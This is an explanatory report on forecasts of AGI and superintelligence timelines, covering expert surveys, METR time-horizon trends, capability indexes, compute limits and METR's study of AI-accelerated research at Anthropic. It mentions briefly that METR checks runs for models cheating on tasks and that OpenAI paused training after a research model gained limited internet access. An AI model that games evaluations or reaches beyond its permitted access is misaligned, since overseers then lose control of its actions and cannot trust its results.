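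Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices mattered. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every possible set of three points, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Errors like this made little difference to the average, while the method of averaging mattered more. A minority of very late answers can keep the mean probability down for centuries, and for the full automation of labour it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

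Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations. His curve puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, so 2047 and 2073 are both defensible summaries of the same survey. He would rather people quote a range than either date, partly because the researchers disagree so widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

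### How the wording changes the answer

The median answers, before any curve-fitting, show how much depended on which form a researcher happened to get:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
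| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers were randomly assigned to give either years or probabilities, so the two groups should have held the same opinions. Yet the typical researcher who gave years thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical researcher who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% dates at 2040 and 2057, which are 17 and 34 years after the survey. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

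Grace and colleagues give both forms of the question equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Either form may influence the answers. Respondents asked for the chance within 40 years may take 40 years to be a sensible period to consider, and those asked for the date by which the chance reaches 90% may assume that there is one.

The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, at nearly seventy years, and has appeared in all three surveys. One possible reason is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would go on undisturbed, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Those asked about occupations had also just estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often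 named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about real jobs one at a time may have made full automation seem harder.

AI Impacts also tried a method that avoids questions about the distant future. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If ten years of work covered a third of the distance, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116, although reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is easier than reaching it in all of them.

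### What researchers expect after HLMI

Only one of the survey's questions provides direct evidence about superintelligence, and 282 of the researchers answered it. The question appears in full in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" a given number of years later. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

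Good argued that this step would be quick, but the typical researcher evidently doubts it. If HLMI arrived in 2047 and the chance of superintelligence then rose evenly between the two answers, it would reach 50% around 2071. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different groups of people. The question also defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no cleverer than a person would count if it cost a thousandth as much. If anything, then, these researchers expected superintelligence in the usual sense later than their answers suggest.

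Another 299 respondents judged a version of Good's argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely. A third group estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress, with medians of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

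These opinions about what would follow HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. In 2023 researchers had little evidence about AI speeding up AI research, so they had little reason to reconsider.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

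For the panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same report defines the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition is closer to TED-AI, and it isn't clear how many panellists had it in mind.

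The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that possibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. On the experts' forecasts, AGI becomes more likely than not overall once the conditional chance passes 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if that chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

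The panellists were also forecasting each other's opinions, because the question is when more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They might not agree until long after it does. If Ord is right that AGI has no clear boundary, like a cloud whose edge nobody can find from inside, they could disagree for years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will take five more years to agree could reasonably answer 2045.

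An earlier LEAP question caused similar confusion. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and the institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would have answered 25%. The institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids that mistake because panellists gave a probability, though it was the probability of a vote's outcome.

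The LEAP question closest to superintelligence is about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A superintelligence might exist for a while before changing the world that much, so these figures are at best a loose guide to when the panel expects one. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average had risen by only 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

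The panel gave all these answers about six months before METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. Before the wave closed, the length of software task that AI can complete, one of the measures, had already reached the range that the median panellists expected for the end of the year.

### Groups with earlier dates

Metaculus publishes combined forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the predicted time to AGI, as Metaculus defines it, had fallen from fifty years to about five, counted from 2025, even when the definition includes robotics. That puts AGI at about 2030.

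Metaculus also has a question on how long superintelligence will take to follow "weak AGI". When asked for his own estimate, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris declined because it might "depend substantially on finicky details" of the definitions. He said this in the discussion beneath *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports the views of 59 attendees of a private meeting on existential risk in 2026.

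Those 59 answered in February. AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030. Nobody put the 50% date later than 2045, so every answer was earlier than the date AI Impacts had derived for HLMI.

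The narrow range means that different people's medians are close together, but each person may still be very uncertain about the date. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, as one commenter on the survey points out.

### Why the dates are decades apart

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
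| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | By early 2026 | AGI, on Metaculus's definitions | About 2030 |
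| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of jobs | 2033 |

All of these milestones are about what AI systems can do by themselves, so their dates are not evidence about when people might merge with computers.

Some of the spread comes from definitions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave even odds that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50. The higher threshold doubled the wait, so it makes a large difference that HLMI requires "every task" while the safety leaders' AGI requires 90% of jobs. But LEAP's experts gave a much later date than the safety leaders even though LEAP's milestone is easier in one respect, since it leaves out physical work. One of the safety leaders said that limiting the question to computer jobs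 would have brought their dates forward by one to three years.

AI Impacts' researchers gave different dates from the other groups partly because they answered earlier. In 2023 they thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but AI solved one in three. They would presumably give earlier dates for HLMI now. But LEAP's experts and the safety leaders gave dates seventeen years apart, even though they answered within three months of each other.

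Survey results also depend on who is asked, and people who expect AGI to take centuries seldom attend conferences about it. Attendees of the 2018 conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two broader AI conferences that year. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey with the same problem. Of its 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AGI group was also the most eager to reply.

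Selection affects the safety leaders even more, since people who think AGI is far off have little reason to make a career of preventing its dangers. One critic of the survey added that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos to read. The organisers accepted that the group was selected, but thought many participants had answered before reading much.

A similar gap appears between forecasts for milestones with the same name. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a self-selected group as roughly "junior AI professionals". Half of this group expected HLMI by 2030, seventeen years before the AI Impacts date.

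None of this shows that the people with early dates are wrong. Some may have gone into AI safety because the evidence alarmed them, and the group that Epoch AI studied made mostly accurate forecasts of AI's scores on research-related tests in 2025. But because of selection, their median can't represent expert opinion in general. LEAP's experts are more varied, but they were selected too, and an economist on the panel may follow AI less closely than a junior safety researcher.

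80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts of five groups of experts and concluded that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. The shift in the same direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups read the same news and one another's forecasts. Better definitions would not end all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will come.

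## Measured trends in AI capability and computing power

METR plots the length of software task that each AI model can complete against the model's release date, and that length has risen steeply since 2019. Forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AGI will arrive, and people who disagree about the date are often looking at this same chart. Investors watch it too. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

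### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart shows each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. A task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system, where each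 fix exposes another fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

It then runs the AI model six times on every task, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for any in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones:

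P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the t at which P is 80%. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

These numbers are close to METR's measurements for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026. METR put the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon at about three hours. The investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon as four hours.

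The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

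*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results up to February 2026. The last two rows are newer, and the Astra figure comes from a different set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
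| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week |

### From a growth rate to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the speed-up comes from the change in tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

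METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

To extend the line to some target length, count the doublings needed and multiply by the doubling time D:

months to wait = D × log₂(target / h)

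Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a work-month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7 doublings, or about 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower. The table also gives the dates for a starting point of a 40-hour week in November 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
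|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

The newer starting point hardly changes the dates, which are much earlier than METR's original projection. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives that projection as late 2028 to early 2031 for tasks that take a person a month of work.

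A rise from 16 hours to 40 in eight months is 1.3 doublings, or one every six months. That looks slower than METR's trend, but the comparison is weak because the true figure for Mythos could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

The growth rate is fairly solid. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* without treating the human task times as exact, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons were less stable. If METR's timings are off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would shift the dates by four to eight months.

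Each doubling may not be an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may be an artefact. It can't all be, because growth was just as fast beyond that stretch, with 4.6 doublings in fifteen months from o1's 40 minutes to Mythos's 16 hours.

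### Indexes that combine many tests

METR's chart covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A capabilities index is broader, since it combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The best known is Epoch AI's, the ECI. It uses the same kind of curve as METR but works out how hard each test is from the scores of the AI models, without timing any people:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

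C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test. If an old model and a new one have both taken an easy benchmark, and the new one has also taken a hard benchmark, the new model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, and the old model can be placed on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

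Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies the same approach to the company's own test results, so outsiders can't recompute it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on the AECI in finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

The indexes and the time horizon mostly move together. Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used the AECI to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the work week that METR found. But the measures can differ for a single model. Mythos seemed to leap ahead on METR's chart, yet Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off trend on the ECI. A model that is unusually good at coding would produce that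 pattern.

Gregory Lewis objects to using any such index to measure how fast AI is improving. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, he argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A five-point gain near the bottom of a scale may not represent the same amount of progress as one near the top, so a bend in the line doesn't by itself show that AI progress is speeding up. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because an hour means something outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps for an AI either.

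### Hard problems solved, easy questions missed

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

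AI also solved previously unsolved problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a machine checked the proof. AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

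These results can't be plotted on METR's chart. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had no human completion time, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859 without success. AI proved it in the same month that METR estimated the time horizon at about a week. The time a person needs for a task is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI.

AI also still fails at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but resemble ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with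 text.

The drop to 86% is about what we would expect if a model independently had a 97% chance of being right on each of five attempts (0.97⁵ ≈ 86%). If the models failed the same few questions every time, the consistent score would stay near 97%. Their mistakes therefore seem to be scattered, which is a serious handicap in long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an AI has the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is about a third as long. This would give Mythos an 80% horizon of five hours, somewhat more than METR measured. Occasional random errors may therefore explain much of the failure on long tasks,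 but some tasks also seem to be beyond a given AI however often it tries, as a third of the two-hour tasks were for GPT-5.

### Reliability and ordinary work

Marcus mainly objects that the METR chart sets a low bar by using a 50% success rate. An engineer who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job. METR answers that its 50% and 80% lines rise at a similar rate, so it expects the 99% line to do the same, though it would need many more tasks to measure it. If that is right, requiring more reliability only delays the dates. On the curve with β = 1, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace.

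Figures from inside OpenAI suggest that this doesn't hold for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of AI agents on research tasks at the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve fitted to each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a crude calculation, and the 80% points lie well outside the range of the data. But it shows that the same figures can support either rapid progress or almost none, depending on how much reliability the job requires.

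Naam prefers the 80% figure. He puts it at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and impossible requests, and at nine minutes for Google. The horizons implied by the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that the famous charts are increasingly wrong about real work. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

Differences in how well people know a project can explain much of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says that someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. That leaves a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. The growth of the gap is harder to explain, though researchers may also have been giving their agents harder work as the agents improved.

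METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, works best on tasks that can be checked this way. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or AI systems and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. He also considers METR's human testers too few and too unrepresentative, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion goes too far, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs and found similar exponential growth. But the horizons varied enormously between areas, and METR expects them to range over several powers of ten across all paid work.

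For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI that METR's staff could use in their own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal notes that a year earlier METR had rated every model's test designs "clearly below the bar", while it rated Claude Opus 5.5's as borderline above it.

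An earlier experiment measured open-ended research in dollars. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had been competing since 2024. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of improvement. The two best AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Above a budget of about $3,300, none of the six was better value than a person. These figures are dated, because much stronger models have come out since. But like the rest of the evidence, they show AI doing best on the cheap, early part of a research problem and falling behind as the problem gets harder.

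### No time horizon marks superintelligence

Even if the trend continues exactly as METR measured it, forecasters can't use it to date superintelligence without choosing the horizon at which superintelligence begins, and nobody knows what that is. Kokotajlo's possible thresholds for the full automation of coding alone range from a work-month to a hundred work-years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI reaches a work-month in July 2027 and a hundred work-years in July 2030. If it doubles every seven months, AI reaches a hundred work-years in January 2034. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the trend.

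METR's measure also cannot extend to superintelligence, because it rates a task by how long people take to do it, and a task that no person can do has no rating. An AI could complete every task on METR's list, however long, and still be no better than a good human engineer. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar point about AGI, arguing that the study offered little evidence about it except against the most aggressive forecasts.

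In practice the tests are failing sooner than that. METR can measure a model's horizon only if some tasks are too hard for the model, and by early 2026 it was running short of such tasks. Version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May the group added a warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. That spring METR also published early results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark on which AI agents completed some tasks that would take people weeks. The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too.

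The usual reply from people with early dates is that a straight extrapolation is too cautious, because growth may be steeper than exponential. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one without learning much more, whereas going from one minute to two may take real new skill. If later doublings are easier, each will take less time than the one before. Let the first take D months and each later one a fraction r of the time of the last. All the doublings there could ever be then fit into a finite time:

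D + Dr + Dr² + … = D / (1 − r)

With D = 3.6 months and an invented r of 0.9, the total is 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. AI would reach a work-year in March 2028 instead of July 2028, and a hundred work-years in January 2029 instead of July 2030. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do tasks that people can do, whatever their length.

There is some evidence for this view. In early 2025, the best model had a time horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about three and a half hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result for questions that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its team had predicted horizons of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the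 decade, but Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

METR tried steeper curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. That test covers models only up to March 2025, so it can't rule out that growth later became faster than exponential. But the doubling time in the November update, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is no shorter than the 89 days METR had found in January for models since 2024. The sets of tasks differ, so this isn't conclusive, but if the doubling time had kept shrinking, that should have shown up by now. The safest reading is that growth shifted to a faster rate around 2023 or 2024 and has stayed there.

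### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Each point on these charts took more computing power than the last, and that growth can't continue forever. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. It found that electric power was the tightest limit on further growth, followed by chips. It still expected enough power in 2030 for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 needed. If growth continued at fourfold a year from GPT-4's release, companies would reach that limit near the end of 2029.

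Most of the early dates for superintelligence fall before then, so on this estimate limits on power and chips don't rule them out. Those limits matter more to anyone who expects the trend to lead to superintelligence in the 2030s. If growth in time horizons depended entirely on growth in computing power, and that growth immediately slowed from fourfold a year to twofold, time horizons would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. The projected date for a time horizon of one work-year would then move from July 2028 to April 2030.

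The assumption is too strong, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on those chips, so a chip shortage would probably slow improvements in methods as well as growth in computing power.

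Progress could also slow because of limits on how fast companies can expand reinforcement learning. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and links the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not shown up by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

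Money may run short before electricity does. The Indian Express describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping METR's trend line rising, which they can do only while investors believe it will. On 5 November, the day METR published its report on Anthropic, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data-centre construction. Over October and November an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices don't shut down existing computers, and a data centre takes a year or more to build, so if funding has become harder to get, the effect should be small in 2027 and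 larger from 2028. That would affect forecasts for the end of the decade more than Musk's or Amodei's.

Companies and governments could also slow AI down deliberately. OpenAI has done so twice. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and a second pause, in September, lasted eleven days and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Together the pauses lasted about a quarter of one doubling time, and other companies kept training during them. Even if the pauses had stopped all progress everywhere, they would have delayed the dates in the table by less than a month.

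Amodei's September essay called on the leading companies to pace themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, went further in November. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Such a pause has no fixed length, so extrapolating from a trend can't account for it. Unless it also covered chips and data centres, companies' computing power would keep growing during the pause.

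## What has been observed inside AI companies

Charts of released models show how fast AI is improving but not why. AI companies also use stronger models internally before the public can test them. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as Good's argument requires, the signs should appear first inside those companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study so far of whether this is happening, and in November 2026 it led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward.

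### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to study Anthropic from the inside, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

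The scores included those of models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that finished training between July and October. In the documentation for Haiku 5.5, a small public model, Anthropic had said its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as in an earlier period. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

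METR reached four main conclusions:

- Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Taking all the evidence together, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR.
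- AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident that it had understood all the possible ones.

METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So the researchers' expectations can't easily explain the result.

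Outsiders can't check most of it, though. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

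Zvi thinks the redactions suggest that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about how to combine it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

### Comparing two slopes

The figure of 1.9 comes from a simple comparison. Plot each model's AECI score against its date, fit one line to the models before October 2025 and another to those after it, and divide the slopes:

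acceleration = points gained per year after / points gained per year before

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay replotted METR's graph and put the recent slope at about 29 points a year. An acceleration by a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. At that rate, last year's gain would have taken nearly two years.

The ratio depends as much on the earlier slope as on the recent one. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate for that period was 20 points a year, the same recent progress would give an acceleration of only 1.45. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because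 other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

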